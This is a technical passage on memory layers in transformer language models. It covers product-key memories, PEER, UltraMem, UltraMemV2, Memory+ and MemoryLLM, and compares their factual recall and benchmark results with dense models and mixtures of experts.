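Lample and colleagues never replaced more than three feed-forward layers in one model, so the remaining layers could do whatever the memory could not. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Approximating Two-Layer Feedforward Networks for Efficient Transformers*, replaced all of them and kept the total number of parameters equal. With 47 million parameters, the ordinary transformer had a perplexity of 11.81 on WikiText-103. The version with product-key memories did worse, at 13.96 with softmax and 12.77 with ReLU. At 262 million parameters, the ordinary transformer was still ahead, with 9.46 against 9.98 for the better of the two memory versions. The memories were at somewhat of a disadvantage because they had no query network and used the two halves of the hidden state directly as half-queries. They also did much less computation per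 token.

A second experiment in the same paper shows that selecting only a few slots was probably not the problem. Csordás and colleagues trained transformers with ordinary feed-forward layers of 2,053 slots, but let each layer use only its strongest slots for any token. Perplexity was 11.74 with 128 slots, slightly better than without the restriction, and 11.86 with 64. A layer can therefore use about 6 percent of its slots without performing worse, as long as every slot has a full key of its own. The restriction was milder than it sounds, since fewer than 200 slots per layer were active on average in the unrestricted model, but the result is still good evidence that selection isn't the problem, at least in small models. The product-key memory more likely performs worse because it builds a great many keys from a few shared halves.

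Kim and Jung (2020), in *Large Product Key Memory for Pretrained Language Models*, had already found a different problem: a memory could improve a model's word prediction without improving its results on later tasks. They put memories into two of the 12 layers of BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words and that users then fine-tune, or train further, for a particular task. Replacing the feed-forward layer with a memory lowered perplexity on a collection of books from 6.18 to 5.53 after equal training. But after fine-tuning, the average score on GLUE, a set of language understanding tests, was 83.8 with or without the memory.

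Nearly all slots were in use by the usual measure, but when Kim and Jung counted a slot only if it was the best match for some token, the memory in layer 4 used 2.2 percent of its slots. They attribute this to what they call catastrophic drift. A slot that no token selects keeps its old value while the rest of the network changes, and the longer the slot goes unselected, the less likely it is to become useful again.

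Their remedy was to keep the feed-forward layer and add the memory beside it, so that the block adds both outputs to the hidden state. This raised the figure for layer 4 from 2.2 to 75 percent. They also tried training the model without a memory first and inserting the memory afterwards:

| Memory | Best-match use, layer 4 | Perplexity on books | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with the longer training | – | 5.88 | 84.0 |
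| In place of the feed-forward layer, from the start | 2.2% | 5.53 | 83.8 |
| Beside it, from the start | 75.0% | 5.45 | 84.1 |
| In its place, inserted later | 97.4% | 5.22 | 85.0 |
| Beside it, inserted later | 98.2% | 5.14 | 85.3 |

The table is only weak evidence that the feed-forward layer does something a memory cannot. When the memory was added after the rest of the network had settled, replacing the layer worked nearly as well as keeping it, and the model that kept it had 9 million more parameters. Most of the benefit of keeping the layer in this experiment came from easier training. Keeping the layer also changes what the experiment can test, because the feed-forward layer can do whatever the memory does badly.

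### When a slot becomes a neuron

Each value in a product-key memory is a fixed vector. The input determines whether the layer uses it and how much weight it gets. But the softmax makes the weight of every selected slot positive, so the layer always adds some of that slot's value and cannot subtract it. *Mixture of A Million Experts* (He, 2024) criticizes such values because they "cannot vary according to the inputs", and replaces each one with a tiny network.

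He's design, PEER, keeps the product keys and the top-k search. Each slot now has two vectors besides its key, u and v, and the output is

$$f(x) = \sum_{h}\sum_{i \in I_h} w_i\, \sigma(u_i \cdot x)\, v_i,$$

where h runs over the heads, I_h is the set of slots that head h selects, and σ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU. The expression σ(uᵢ·x)vᵢ is a feed-forward layer with a single neuron. So the input meets two tests: the product key decides whether the slot takes part, and u decides how strongly it responds.

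In the worked example, the two winning slots had weights of 0.52 and 0.48. A product-key memory returns 0.52v₁ + 0.48v₂ for every input that gives these slots these weights. If u₁·x = 2, u₂·x = −1 and σ is ReLU, PEER returns about 1.05v₁, and the second slot adds nothing even though the search selected it.

If each head selects just one slot, its softmax weight is 1, and the formula reduces to an ordinary feed-forward layer with one neuron per head. PEER can therefore be seen as assembling a small feed-forward layer for each token from about a million neurons. The models in He's paper used eight heads with 16 slots each, or 128 neurons per token. Unlike the largest memory of 2019, they used nearly every slot without batch normalisation.

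PEER reached a lower perplexity than product-key memory for the same training computation, but it also had about twice as many parameters, because it had equally many slots and stored two vectors in each instead of one. In *UltraMemV2*, Huang, Bao and colleagues (2025) matched both the total and the active parameters by giving the version with one-neuron slots half as many slots and letting it select half as many. That version still did clearly better. So for a given number of parameters, it is better to use half of each slot's parameters to respond to the input and half to hold content than to use them all for content.

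An earlier design from the same company, ByteDance, changed the search instead. Huang, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network*, point out that adding half-scores limits which slots can win together. The second-best slot always shares a half-key with the best one, as in the worked example, where both winners use the half-key that scored 0.9. More generally, for half-keys A and B from the first set and P and Q from the second,

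$$s(A,P) + s(B,Q) = s(A,Q) + s(B,P).$$

No input can make slots AP and BQ both score high while AQ and BP both score low, even if AP and BQ are the only slots useful for that input.

Their layer, UltraMem, gives each half-key several scores, in practice two, and combines them through a small trained matrix C:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} R_{ai}\, C_{ab}\, S_{bj}.$$

Here R holds the scores of the first set of half-keys, and S holds the scores of the second set. Suppose C is the identity matrix and the scores are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B, (1, 0) for P and (0, 0.9) for Q. Then AP scores 1, BQ scores 0.9, and AQ and BP both score 0.

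The exactness proof no longer applies, because each half-key no longer has a single score to rank it by. UltraMem approximates C with a simpler matrix that gives each half-key one score. It uses these scores to shortlist half-keys from each set, then applies the full formula to the shortlisted pairs. This method may occasionally miss a good slot.

The new search accounted for 0.008 of the 0.092 total improvement in validation loss over product-key memory. Simpler changes, such as storing twice as many values of half the length, contributed more. UltraMem also splits the memory into smaller ones spread over the depth of the model, and passes each stored value through four different trained matrices so that it serves as four values. The restriction on which slots can be selected together did limit product-key memories, but apparently it was not their main limitation.

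### Where storing ends and computing begins

Lample and colleagues describe their memory as analogous to a sparse feed-forward layer with a very large hidden state. Later designs are even closer to feed-forward layers. UltraMemV2, for example, combines UltraMem's search with PEER's slots and drops the nonlinearity σ, because selecting slots is already nonlinear. The UltraMemV2 paper notes that the result is very similar to a SwiGLU layer, with top-k selection as the activation function.

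| Layer | A slot takes part if | It adds |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer with ReLU | its own match is positive | (x·kᵢ) vᵢ |
| Product-key memory | its key is among the k best | wᵢ vᵢ |
| PEER | its key is among the k best | wᵢ σ(uᵢ·x) vᵢ |
| UltraMemV2 | its key is among the k best | sᵢ (pᵢ·x) vᵢ |

In the last row, sᵢ is the score from the search and pᵢ corresponds to u in PEER. UltraMemV2 then multiplies the sum by one more matrix.

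A slot still differs from a neuron in two ways. A neuron in an ordinary layer is active whenever its own match is good enough, but a slot is active only if its match is among the best. Each neuron also has its own key, whereas a slot in a memory of a million shares each half of its key with a thousand others. These differences have little to do with storing as opposed to computing, since the first only changes the rule for being active and the second is a way to save computation.

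*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) analyzes a layer that selects a fixed number of constants by top-k and averages them with softmax weights. It proves that, with enough constants to choose from, such a layer can approximate any bounded continuous function as closely as one likes. Fixed values and a trained selection rule are therefore enough to compute, so in principle fixed values don't justify saying that a product-key memory stores while PEER computes. The theorem does not show that training will find the right values, or that shared half-keys are flexible enough.

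The number of slots matters. The two-slot ReLU layer from the beginning outputs the absolute value of any number exactly. A lookup that returns one stored constant at a time needs 19 slots to get within 0.05 of the absolute value for numbers between −1 and 1, and it fails outside that range. When the cases follow a rule, a few neurons that apply it can replace a long table. When they don't, as with the capitals of countries, the network has to use capacity on each case. So it is more useful to ask how many inputs a slot serves, and whether it helps with inputs absent from training, than what its formula looks like. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), which studies how language models do arithmetic, also writes its neurons as key-value pairs.

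Kim and Jung's fine-tuning experiments suggest that the slots of a product-key memory do more than hold facts. When they froze the memory of their best model during fine-tuning, its score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 64.1 to 61.6, but its score for answering questions about a given passage hardly changed. The model evidently adapted its slots to help judge grammar, which is hard to describe as looking up a fact.

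A slot is most clearly working as storage when the model writes something into it that no rule could produce. Zhao and Jones (2026), in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory*, built a layer that can do this using the same product-key search. A standard product-key memory is fixed after training, but theirs keeps adjusting the values it selects while the model reads, so that a similar query later retrieves information about what came next. They hid five random six-digit numbers in a long text, each with a four-character label, and asked the model for one of them by its label. In models without full attention over the text, accuracy was often below 10 percent after one reading and rose above 70 percent after several. Because the layer rewrote its slots after each reading, the improvement suggests that it stored the numbers there.

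## Large memory layers against dense models and mixtures of experts

In December 2024, Berges and colleagues at Meta tested whether product-key memories help language models with facts in particular. Most other tests of these memories measured how well a model predicts text, which cannot show this. The researchers put memories into models with 134 million to 8 billion parameters, trained the models on up to a trillion tokens, and asked them factual questions without supplying text that contained the answers. They also compared the memories with mixtures of experts.

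### The Memory+ layer

Their improved layer, Memory+, uses product-key search to choose the 128 slots it reads for each token, 32 for each of four heads. Three of these layers share one pool of slots, which stays the same size however many layers read from it. Each layer replaces a feed-forward layer at a different depth and searches the pool with the hidden state it receives there, so the same slot can contribute early or late in the model.

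Memory+ also has a gate that depends on the input. If m(x) is the weighted sum of values that the lookup returns, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{Mem}(x) = \big(m(x) \odot \mathrm{SiLU}(xW_1)\big)W_2,$$

where W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices. Suppose that two inputs select the same slots with the same weights, so that both retrieve (2, 2). A plain lookup gives both inputs the same output. If the gate is (1, 0) for one input and (0, 1) for the other, Memory+ passes on (2, 0) and (0, 2), and W₂ can turn these into quite different outputs.

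This is the formula of a SwiGLU feed-forward layer with a lookup in place of one of its three matrix products. In the model with 373 million parameters, hidden states have 1,024 numbers, and the matrices in the other two products, W₁ and W₂, together hold about 2.1 million parameters. That is a quarter of the roughly 8.6 million in the feed-forward layer that Memory+ replaces. Some of Memory+'s success could come from this ordinary computation rather than from the lookup.

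The ablations, which change one part of a design at a time, suggest that the gate contributed little. Berges and colleagues ran them on the 373-million-parameter model and measured its loss on the correct answers to factual questions, where lower is better. Adding the gate to a single memory layer lowered this loss from 8.34 to 8.09 on TriviaQA and from 12.13 to 12.05 on Natural Questions. Using three memory layers instead of one, without the gate, lowered it to 7.20 and 11.32.

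Berges and colleagues also tried dividing the same number of memory parameters into more, shorter values. With 16 million values of 64 numbers each, the TriviaQA loss was 8.75, worse than the 8.34 with one million values of 1,024 numbers. If the model mainly needed a separate slot for each fact, the extra slots should have helped. But each token still read 128 values, so it read far fewer parameters when the values were shorter, which could explain the result equally well. Huang and colleagues halved the length of the values in UltraMem while doubling both the number of slots and the number each token reads, and the model improved.

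### Results at equal computation

At each of the four sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters, Berges and colleagues compared a dense model with several larger models that use nearly the same computation per token. These are the results for the models built on a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters:

| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
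| Dense | 1.3B | 7.76 | 32.64 | 13.92 | 72.74 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5B | 8.14 | 31.46 | 15.15 | 73.72 |
| PEER | 3.6B | 12.33 | 42.46 | 15.39 | 73.34 |
| One plain memory layer | 3.4B | 9.83 | 39.47 | 15.46 | 72.29 |
| Memory+ | 3.4B | 13.68 | 42.89 | 16.72 | 75.35 |

HotpotQA asks questions that require two facts, such as where the director of a given film was born. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. Memory+ scored 76 percent higher than the dense model on Natural Questions, 31 percent higher on TriviaQA and 20 percent higher on HotpotQA. PEER, whose slots are single neurons, came close to Memory+ on TriviaQA, so a memory does not need fixed values to improve factual recall.

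The smaller models show the same difference between factual and common-sense questions. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, each Memory+ model scored higher than the next larger dense model, which has about two to three times as many parameters as the model the memory was added to. On PIQA, each scored slightly lower than that larger model.

Berges and colleagues then enlarged the memory and left the rest of the 1.3-billion model unchanged:

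| Slots | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.4B | 13.68 | 42.89 | 16.72 |
| 4 million | 9.8B | 14.43 | 51.18 | 18.59 |
| 16 million | 35.6B | 20.14 | 58.67 | 20.65 |
| 64 million | 138.7B | 20.78 | 62.14 | 20.47 |
| None (Llama 2) | 7B | 25.10 | 64.00 | 25.00 |

The last row is Llama 2, a dense model trained on twice as many tokens with about ten times the computation. The largest memory model nearly matched it on TriviaQA. HotpotQA scores levelled off near 20.5, but this is poor evidence that a larger memory supplies more single facts without helping the model combine them. Natural Questions scores also rose by less than a point with the last increase in memory size, and most of those questions need only one fact. The largest memory model trailed Llama 2 by similar proportions on both benchmarks, reaching 83 percent of its score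 on Natural Questions and 82 percent on HotpotQA.

The largest base model had 8 billion parameters, and the memory added 64 billion more. The table compares the combined model with a dense model trained on the same trillion tokens and with Llama 3.1, a dense model of the same design that Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Benchmark | Dense, 1T tokens | Memory+, 1T tokens | Llama 3.1 8B, 15T tokens |
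|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.62 | 68.15 | 70.36 |
| Natural Questions | 25.24 | 27.06 | 29.45 |
| MMLU | 59.68 | 63.04 | 66.00 |
| HotpotQA | 25.26 | 26.06 | 27.85 |
| HellaSwag | 58.90 | 60.29 | 60.05 |
| OpenBookQA | 34.20 | 34.40 | 34.60 |
| HumanEval | 29.88 | 31.71 | 37.81 |
| MBPP | 44.20 | 42.20 | 48.20 |
| PIQA | 80.52 | 79.82 | 79.16 |

On TriviaQA, the memory closed two thirds of the gap between the dense model and Llama 3.1. The model with the memory solved three more of the 164 HumanEval problems than the dense model but ten fewer of the 500 MBPP problems, so these two benchmarks give no sign that the memory helped with programming. Berges and colleagues report no mathematics benchmark at any model size, so their experiments don't show how a memory affects mathematical ability.

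Part of the advantage may be temporary. Memory+ led the dense model by 8.8 points on MMLU and 5.9 on TriviaQA after 200 billion training tokens, but by only 3.4 and 4.5 after a trillion. Berges and colleagues suggest that a memory helps a model learn facts faster. If so, the lead could shrink further in models trained for as long as Llama 3.1.

### Replacing more feed-forward layers

The memory layers share one pool of slots, so Berges and colleagues could replace more feed-forward layers without adding slots. They tried this in the 24-layer model with 373 million parameters. All three measures are losses.

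| Layers replaced | TriviaQA answers | Natural Questions answers | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.34 | 12.13 | 2.11 |
| 12, 16, 20 | 7.54 | 11.60 | 2.08 |
| 8, 12, 16 | 7.64 | 11.79 | 2.07 |
| 4, 12, 20 | 7.20 | 11.32 | 2.06 |
| 5, 8, 11, 14, 17, 21 | 7.73 | 11.79 | 2.11 |

Three well-spaced memory layers worked best. With six, the training loss was the same as with one. Berges and colleagues conclude that a model needs both feed-forward and memory layers, and that the two are probably complementary. Six may have done worse than three because feed-forward layers do work that a lookup cannot. It may also be because the model became smaller, since each replacement removes a feed-forward layer's active parameters without enlarging the memory pool.

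The losses on factual answers somewhat support the idea that feed-forward layers do different work from memory layers. The model with six memory layers predicted the training text no better than the model with one, but it was clearly better on both sets of factual answers. Compared with the model that replaced layers 8, 12 and 16, its training loss was 0.04 higher, but its loss on Natural Questions was no higher. Removing feed-forward layers seems to have hurt general text prediction more than factual recall. However, the best model with three memory layers did better than the six-layer model on all three measures, so the pattern depends on which placements are compared.

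We can roughly estimate how much removing parameters should raise the loss by itself. Going from three replaced layers to six removes about 26 million parameters, or 9 percent of what remains outside the embeddings and the memory. Among the dense models that Huang and colleagues trained for comparison with UltraMem, going from 151 million to 680 million parameters lowered the loss by 0.32. At that rate, removing 9 percent of the parameters should raise the loss by about 0.02. The actual increase was between 0.03 and 0.05, depending on the placement of the memory layers. However, the two groups used different training data, and removing whole layers may be worse than making every layer slightly narrower. The gap is therefore only weak evidence that the feed-forward layers make some special contribution.

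In a later experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the feed-forward layers and placed the memories beside them, in a design called UltraMemV2. They tried 2, 5, 10 and 20 memory layers in a model with 430 million active parameters, keeping the computation and the total number of slots read per token constant. The average benchmark score rose with each step, by 2.3, 0.9 and 1.1 points, although the validation loss soon stopped improving. Huang and colleagues suspect that Berges and colleagues saw a decline because the memories in that study replaced feed-forward layers. Having many memory layers is therefore not harmful in itself, but this experiment does not show whether the missing feed-forward layers matter because of what they compute or just because of their size.

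Huang and colleagues also varied how a model divides its computation between memory layers and feed-forward layers. Longer keys make the memory search more precise but take more computation, so the researchers narrowed the feed-forward layers to keep total computation and total parameters the same. Training loss was lowest when the memory layers used 17 percent of the computation, and higher at 12 and 27.5 percent. Because total computation was fixed, the higher loss at 27.5 percent fits the idea that a lookup cannot do all of a feed-forward layer's work. But almost any two useful parts of a network would have a best ratio, so the result does not show what that work is.

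### Comparisons with stronger mixtures of experts

An expert and a memory slot differ mainly in size. *Mixture of Lookup Key-Value Experts* (2025) describes memory layers as an extreme case of a mixture of experts, where each expert is a single vector. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) counts every expert as a block of memory. Comparing the two designs therefore shows how best to divide up a model's extra parameters, but it does not compare memory with a design that everyone agrees is not memory.

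In the experiments of Berges and colleagues, Memory+, which divides its parameters into smaller pieces than a mixture of experts does, scored 42.89 on TriviaQA with the 1.3-billion-parameter base model, 11 points more than the mixture of experts. But the mixture scored 31.46, lower than the dense model's 32.64, even though it had almost three times as many parameters as the dense model. Extra experts should not make a model worse at recalling facts, so something was probably wrong with the mixture-of-experts baseline.

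One likely problem is the number of experts, which fell from 16 at the smallest model size to four at the largest. Over this range, the mixture's lead over the dense model on TriviaQA fell from 5.4 points to −1.2, while the lead of Memory+ stayed between 10 and 12 points. Another likely problem is that the mixture was trained with one routing method and evaluated with another. During training, each expert picked the tokens it would process, so a token could go to several experts or to none. During evaluation, each token went to exactly one expert.

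Huang and colleagues compared UltraMem with mixtures that had 32 to 34 experts, of which every token used two. They matched the memory models and the mixtures in both total parameters and computation. The dense models had a twelfth to a fourteenth of the parameters and used slightly less computation. These are the TriviaQA scores:

| Size of the dense model | Dense | Product-key memory | Mixture of experts | UltraMem |
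|---|---|---|---|---|
| 151M | 12.67 | 24.66 | 33.27 | 28.97 |
| 680M | 27.16 | 46.31 | 34.19 | 55.17 |
| 1.6B | 39.65 | 48.92 | 59.56 | 66.38 |

At the largest size, the mixture scored 20 points higher than the dense model and 11 higher than the plain product-key memory. This confirms that a mixture of experts can greatly improve factual recall, and that the baseline of Berges and colleagues was unusually poor. UltraMem scored higher still at the two larger sizes, while the mixture was best at the smallest. The mixture's score hardly changed between the first two rows, although its validation loss fell from 2.63 to 2.39. A single training run can evidently give an odd result on one benchmark, so differences of a few points are weak evidence.

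UltraMem's other gains at the largest size were smaller. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the dense model scored 26.41, the mixture 29.46 and UltraMem 30.63. On DROP, which requires counting or calculating with information from a paragraph, the scores were 22.63, 28.81 and 29.99. A dense model with 6.5 billion parameters was 9 points behind UltraMem on TriviaQA, but slightly ahead on BIG-Bench Hard, at 31.14, and 3 points ahead on DROP, at 33.12. UltraMem did not improve scores on every test of knowledge. On MMLU, all these models scored between 24 and 28 percent, about what guessing gives on four-choice questions.

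By 2025, the usual mixture of experts had improved further and used many small experts, with eight active for each token. In the UltraMemV2 paper, Huang and colleagues write that most earlier memory layers had only matched mixtures with one active expert, and that UltraMem had matched those with two. They compared several designs with OLMoE, an open mixture that has 64 experts and uses eight at a time. All the models in this comparison had 227 million active parameters and 1.2 billion in total, and were trained on 500 billion tokens.

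| Model | Validation loss | HellaSwag | MMLU variant | Winogrande | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 2.845 | 58.9 | 33.0 | 58.9 | 54.6 |
| Memory+ | 2.920 | 53.6 | 32.9 | 56.3 | 52.8 |
| UltraMem | 2.885 | 55.2 | 32.8 | 54.7 | 53.8 |
| UltraMemV2 | 2.853 | 58.1 | 34.0 | 56.4 | 54.4 |

Memory+ no longer had an advantage over this mixture. It matched the mixture on the MMLU variant, which tests knowledge, and did worse on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage. UltraMemV2 was about as good as OLMoE, both in this comparison and in a larger one with 7 billion total parameters. None of the nine benchmarks resembles TriviaQA, where a model has to produce a fact without seeing any answer choices. The table therefore shows that Memory+ is not the better design in general, but it doesn't show that Memory+ loses its lead on facts.

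Huang and colleagues compare their model with ByteDance's own mixture of experts, SeedMoE, and report separate scores for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Both models had 2.5 billion active parameters and 60 billion in total. Training had a main stage of 1.6 trillion tokens and a second stage of 250 billion high-quality tokens with a falling learning rate.

| Benchmark group | SeedMoE, main stage | UltraMemV2, main stage | SeedMoE, both stages | UltraMemV2, both stages |
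|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 73.1 | 75.1 | 79.1 | 80.3 |
| Reasoning | 72.5 | 71.5 | 76.9 | 76.8 |
| Mathematics | 64.4 | 61.2 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Code | 43.4 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 55.8 |

After the main stage, the memory model was ahead on knowledge and behind on everything else, as expected if slots are better at storing facts than at other work. After the second stage, it had caught up on reasoning and moved ahead on mathematics and code, so the early deficit was not a fixed limit of the design. Every block of UltraMemV2 also contains a feed-forward layer, and the memory only had to supplement it. On a harder set of benchmarks, the two models were level on knowledge after both stages, at 35.6 each.

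UltraMemV2 also did better on several tests of recall from a long prompt. For example, it scored 31.2 against the mixture of experts' 25.0 on memorising material over several rounds of conversation. These tests measure memory for the context, which an ordinary transformer handles largely through attention. The mixture in this comparison had half as many total parameters but did much better on multi-hop reasoning over the prompt, scoring 34.8 against UltraMemV2's 17.7.

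### Whether facts follow the number of parameters

Every design that gained on factual questions also had more parameters than the dense model it was compared with. Factual recall may depend only on the number of parameters. If so, the success of memory layers would show that storing more facts takes more parameters, but it would not be evidence that key-value lookup suits facts or that ordinary transformers store facts in their feed-forward layers.

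The best evidence for this explanation comes from Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, who compared dense models with mixtures of experts. They began with a proof about pure memorisation. A model receives n random sequences, each with an arbitrary label of +1 or −1, and has to reproduce the labels. There are 2ⁿ possible ways to label the sequences, and a dense model needs a different setting of its parameters for each of them, so it needs about n parameters. A mixture can send each sequence to one of K experts, and each expert then only has to memorise about n/K labels. Leaving out constants and logarithms, with hidden states of length m the mixture needs

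$$\frac{n}{K} + Km \ \text{ active parameters and } \ n + Km \ \text{ in total.}$$

For a million sequences, hidden states of length 100 and 100 experts, this gives about 20,000 active parameters, whereas the dense model uses all of its roughly one million. The mixture of experts also has about a million parameters in total, so it reduces computation but not the number of parameters needed to store the labels.

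Experiments with phone books matched the proof. Jelassi and colleagues trained 12-layer models on invented lists of up to three million names and eight-digit numbers, and looked for the longest list from which a model could recall more than 90 percent of the numbers exactly. This length depended on the total number of parameters in both dense models and mixtures of experts, even when each token used only two of 64 experts. Similarly, *MoRE* (September 2026) proposes a design with more parameters than a mixture of experts for the same computation, and reports that it memorised more phone-book entries than the mixture at every size tested.

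Jelassi and colleagues contrasted this with a reasoning task in which models had to find the shortest path between two points in a graph. The models trained on a million 50-point graphs and then had to solve new ones. Making the model wider improved performance, but adding experts did not reliably help.

They explain this with another proof, about the simpler problem of whether two given points in a graph, s and d, have a neighbour in common. A one-layer dense transformer can solve it if its hidden state has one coordinate for each point. Attention adds up the neighbours of s and the neighbours of d, so the coordinate of a common neighbour receives a contribution from each. The feed-forward layer then only has to check whether some coordinate is large enough. If the hidden state is much narrower and there are few attention heads, attention cannot pass on enough information about the two sets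 of neighbours. Adding experts cannot recover the missing information, because they receive only the output of attention.

The proof makes no assumption about what the layer after attention computes, so the same limit would apply to a memory layer with a billion slots or an enormous dense feed-forward layer. The proof therefore shows that this task needs wide hidden states or many attention heads. It does not show that feed-forward layers reason while experts memorise.

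The same caution applies to the language models that Jelassi and colleagues trained next. These models had 20 layers and up to 2.1 billion parameters. Some trained on about 63 billion tokens of web text, synthetic textbooks and Wikipedia, and others on a similar amount of mathematics. On five factual benchmarks, including TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, mixtures of experts did about as well as dense models with the same total number of parameters. On common sense and mathematics, they did worse than those dense models, and the number of active parameters predicted scores better than the total did. But with a fixed number of layers and two experts per token, a model can only get more active parameters by becoming wider, which also makes its attention matrices larger.

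Among models with equal perplexity, the mixtures did better than the dense models on factual questions and about equally well on reasoning. The extra parameters of a mixture therefore seem to improve prediction partly by storing facts. Among the models trained on mathematics, above 159 million parameters, the mixtures had a larger performance gap than the dense models between problems from their training data and new problems, which suggests that the mixtures had memorised more.

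Jelassi and colleagues gave each feed-forward layer in these models d hidden units instead of the usual 4d. Attention therefore held more than half of each block's parameters in the dense models, while the experts held most of the parameters in the mixtures. If transformers could store facts only in feed-forward layers, the dense models should have recalled fewer facts than mixtures of the same total size, but they recalled about as many. This complicates the memory account because it suggests that a transformer can also store facts in its attention parameters, though the experiment did not test where the facts were stored.

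Other experiments contradict the rule that models with equal total parameters have equal recall. Berges and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues in the UltraMem paper, trained models of several sizes on the same data, so we can compare a dense model with a memory model and a mixture of experts that have somewhat more total parameters but far fewer active ones. The table gives each model's total parameters and TriviaQA score.

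| Experiments | Dense | Memory model | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berges and colleagues | 720M: 24.85 | 937M: 18.77 | 984M: 13.08 |
| Berges and colleagues | 1.3B: 32.64 | 1.43B: 28.10 | 1.83B: 19.94 |
| Huang and colleagues | 1.6B: 39.65 | 2.03B: 28.97 | 2.04B: 33.27 |
| Huang and colleagues | 6.5B: 57.28 | 8.93B: 55.17 | 8.95B: 34.19 |

In every row, the dense model is the smallest and recalls the most. A parameter in a dense model therefore contributes more to factual recall than one in a memory or an expert, though it also requires far more computation. Jelassi and colleagues found no such difference, and it is not clear why. Their models trained on much less text, which included three passes over Wikipedia and the training questions of the benchmarks. This may have made the facts easier to learn and retrieve, so that storage space was the main limit.

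The form of the parameters also affects factual recall when total parameters and computation are equal. At the largest size in the UltraMem paper, the plain product-key memory scored 48.92 on TriviaQA, the mixture of experts 59.56 and UltraMem 66.38, all with about 21 billion parameters. Still, for a given amount of computation, adding parameters nearly always improves factual recall, and usually improves it more than other abilities.

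The number of slots each token reads also matters. Huang and colleagues trained two versions of UltraMemV2, one with 120 billion total parameters that read 256 slots per token in each memory layer, and one with 60 billion that read 768. After the main stage of training, the larger model scored lower on knowledge, at 73.6 against 75.1. After the second stage, it was 0.4 points ahead on knowledge but 3.4 points behind on code.

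## Memories addressed by the tokens alone

All the memory layers described so far search their slots with the hidden state. When a model completes the sentence "The country where Machu Picchu lies has its capital in", the hidden state may already encode by the middle of the network that the country is Peru. A product-key memory can then search with a query equivalent to "Peru, capital". If the answer is right, it is hard to tell how much the slots contributed and how much the earlier computation did.

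A token-addressed memory avoids this problem because its address depends only on the current token or the last few. The model can compute every address before it runs its first layer, and later computation can't change them. A memory that uses only the current token returns the same vector for the final "in" of the Machu Picchu sentence as for any other "in". It can supply information about Peru only at the tokens of "Machu Picchu", and attention then has to carry that information to the end of the sentence.

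A product-key memory learns its rule for selecting slots, and it can use that rule to compute. A token-addressed memory's selection rule is fixed before training, so the rest of the network has to do all the context-dependent work. If a token-addressed memory could replace ordinary feed-forward layers without making the model worse, that would be much better evidence that those layers retrieve.

### Feed-forward layers that see only the current token

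Jaiswal and colleagues, a group at Apple, tried this with every feed-forward layer of a transformer. In their design, MemoryLLM, block L computes

$$X_{L+1} = X_L + \mathrm{Attn}(X_L) + \mathrm{FF}_L(X_0),$$

where X_L stands for the hidden states that enter the block and X₀ for the token embeddings. The feed-forward layers keep their usual three matrices but read only the embedding of the current token, whatever their depth. Each layer also has its own normalisation of X₀, which helped training converge.

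The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and each of these layers can receive only one input per token. After training, one can therefore run every token through every layer once, store the outputs in a table and discard the layers. For the largest model, which has 24 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, the table has 128,256 × 24 × 2,048 entries, or about 6.3 billion. The layers that produce it have only about 805 million parameters, so the table must be highly redundant. Storing it with 4 bits per number instead of 16 raised perplexity on WikiText-2 only from 24.35 to 24.44.

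During training, the layers still compute their outputs from embeddings, and similar tokens can share slots. After training, a lookup table could do everything the layers do. The table below compares MemoryLLM with ordinary transformers after 50 billion training tokens. For MemoryLLM, it counts only the attention matrices as active.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Perplexity on C4 | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
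|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 737M | 737M | 19.73 | 25.49 |
| MemoryLLM | 1,208M | 402M | 20.93 | 27.26 |
| MemoryLLM | 737M | 245M | 22.08 | 29.98 |
| Ordinary | 265M | 265M | 23.19 | 32.22 |

MemoryLLM's perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, is 12 percent higher than that of an ordinary transformer with the same total number of parameters. Even the version with 1.2 billion parameters does worse than the ordinary model with 737 million. Ordinary feed-forward layers evidently benefit a good deal from input that includes context, so they must do more than a lookup by single tokens.

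It is less clear how much the tables contribute. The last two rows suggest that they help, but the two models also differ in attention. MemoryLLM's 245 million active parameters are all in attention, as four 1,600 × 1,600 matrices in each of 24 layers, while the narrower ordinary model has only about 88 million attention parameters. A better control would be a transformer with MemoryLLM's attention layers and no feed-forward layers, especially since Ndubuaku and colleagues found that attention alone can do surprisingly well.

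The finite set of inputs makes these layers easier to inspect than ordinary ones. Jaiswal and colleagues recorded how strongly each token activates each slot and grouped tokens with similar activation patterns. They found clusters of punctuation marks, personal names and places, which suggests that related tokens activate the same slots. However, related tokens usually have similar embeddings, and even an untrained layer gives similar outputs for similar inputs. The clusters may therefore reflect the embeddings more than what the layers learned to store.

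### Giving part of the context back

Jaiswal and colleagues also built an intermediate design, Flex-MemoryLLM. If h is the length of the hidden state, a feed-forward layer in their models has about 8h² parameters. Flex-MemoryLLM moves h², 2h² or 3h² of these into a separate module that takes the hidden state, which includes context, as input. The rest stay in a feed-forward layer that takes only the token embedding as input.

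A model with 1.2 billion parameters, including 3h² in the new module, came close to the perplexity of an ordinary model of the same size after both had trained on 150 billion tokens. Replacing the token-only part with the table leaves 704 million active parameters. This version also did better than an ordinary model with 737 million parameters, so the token-only part seems useful, although the smaller ordinary model was again narrower.

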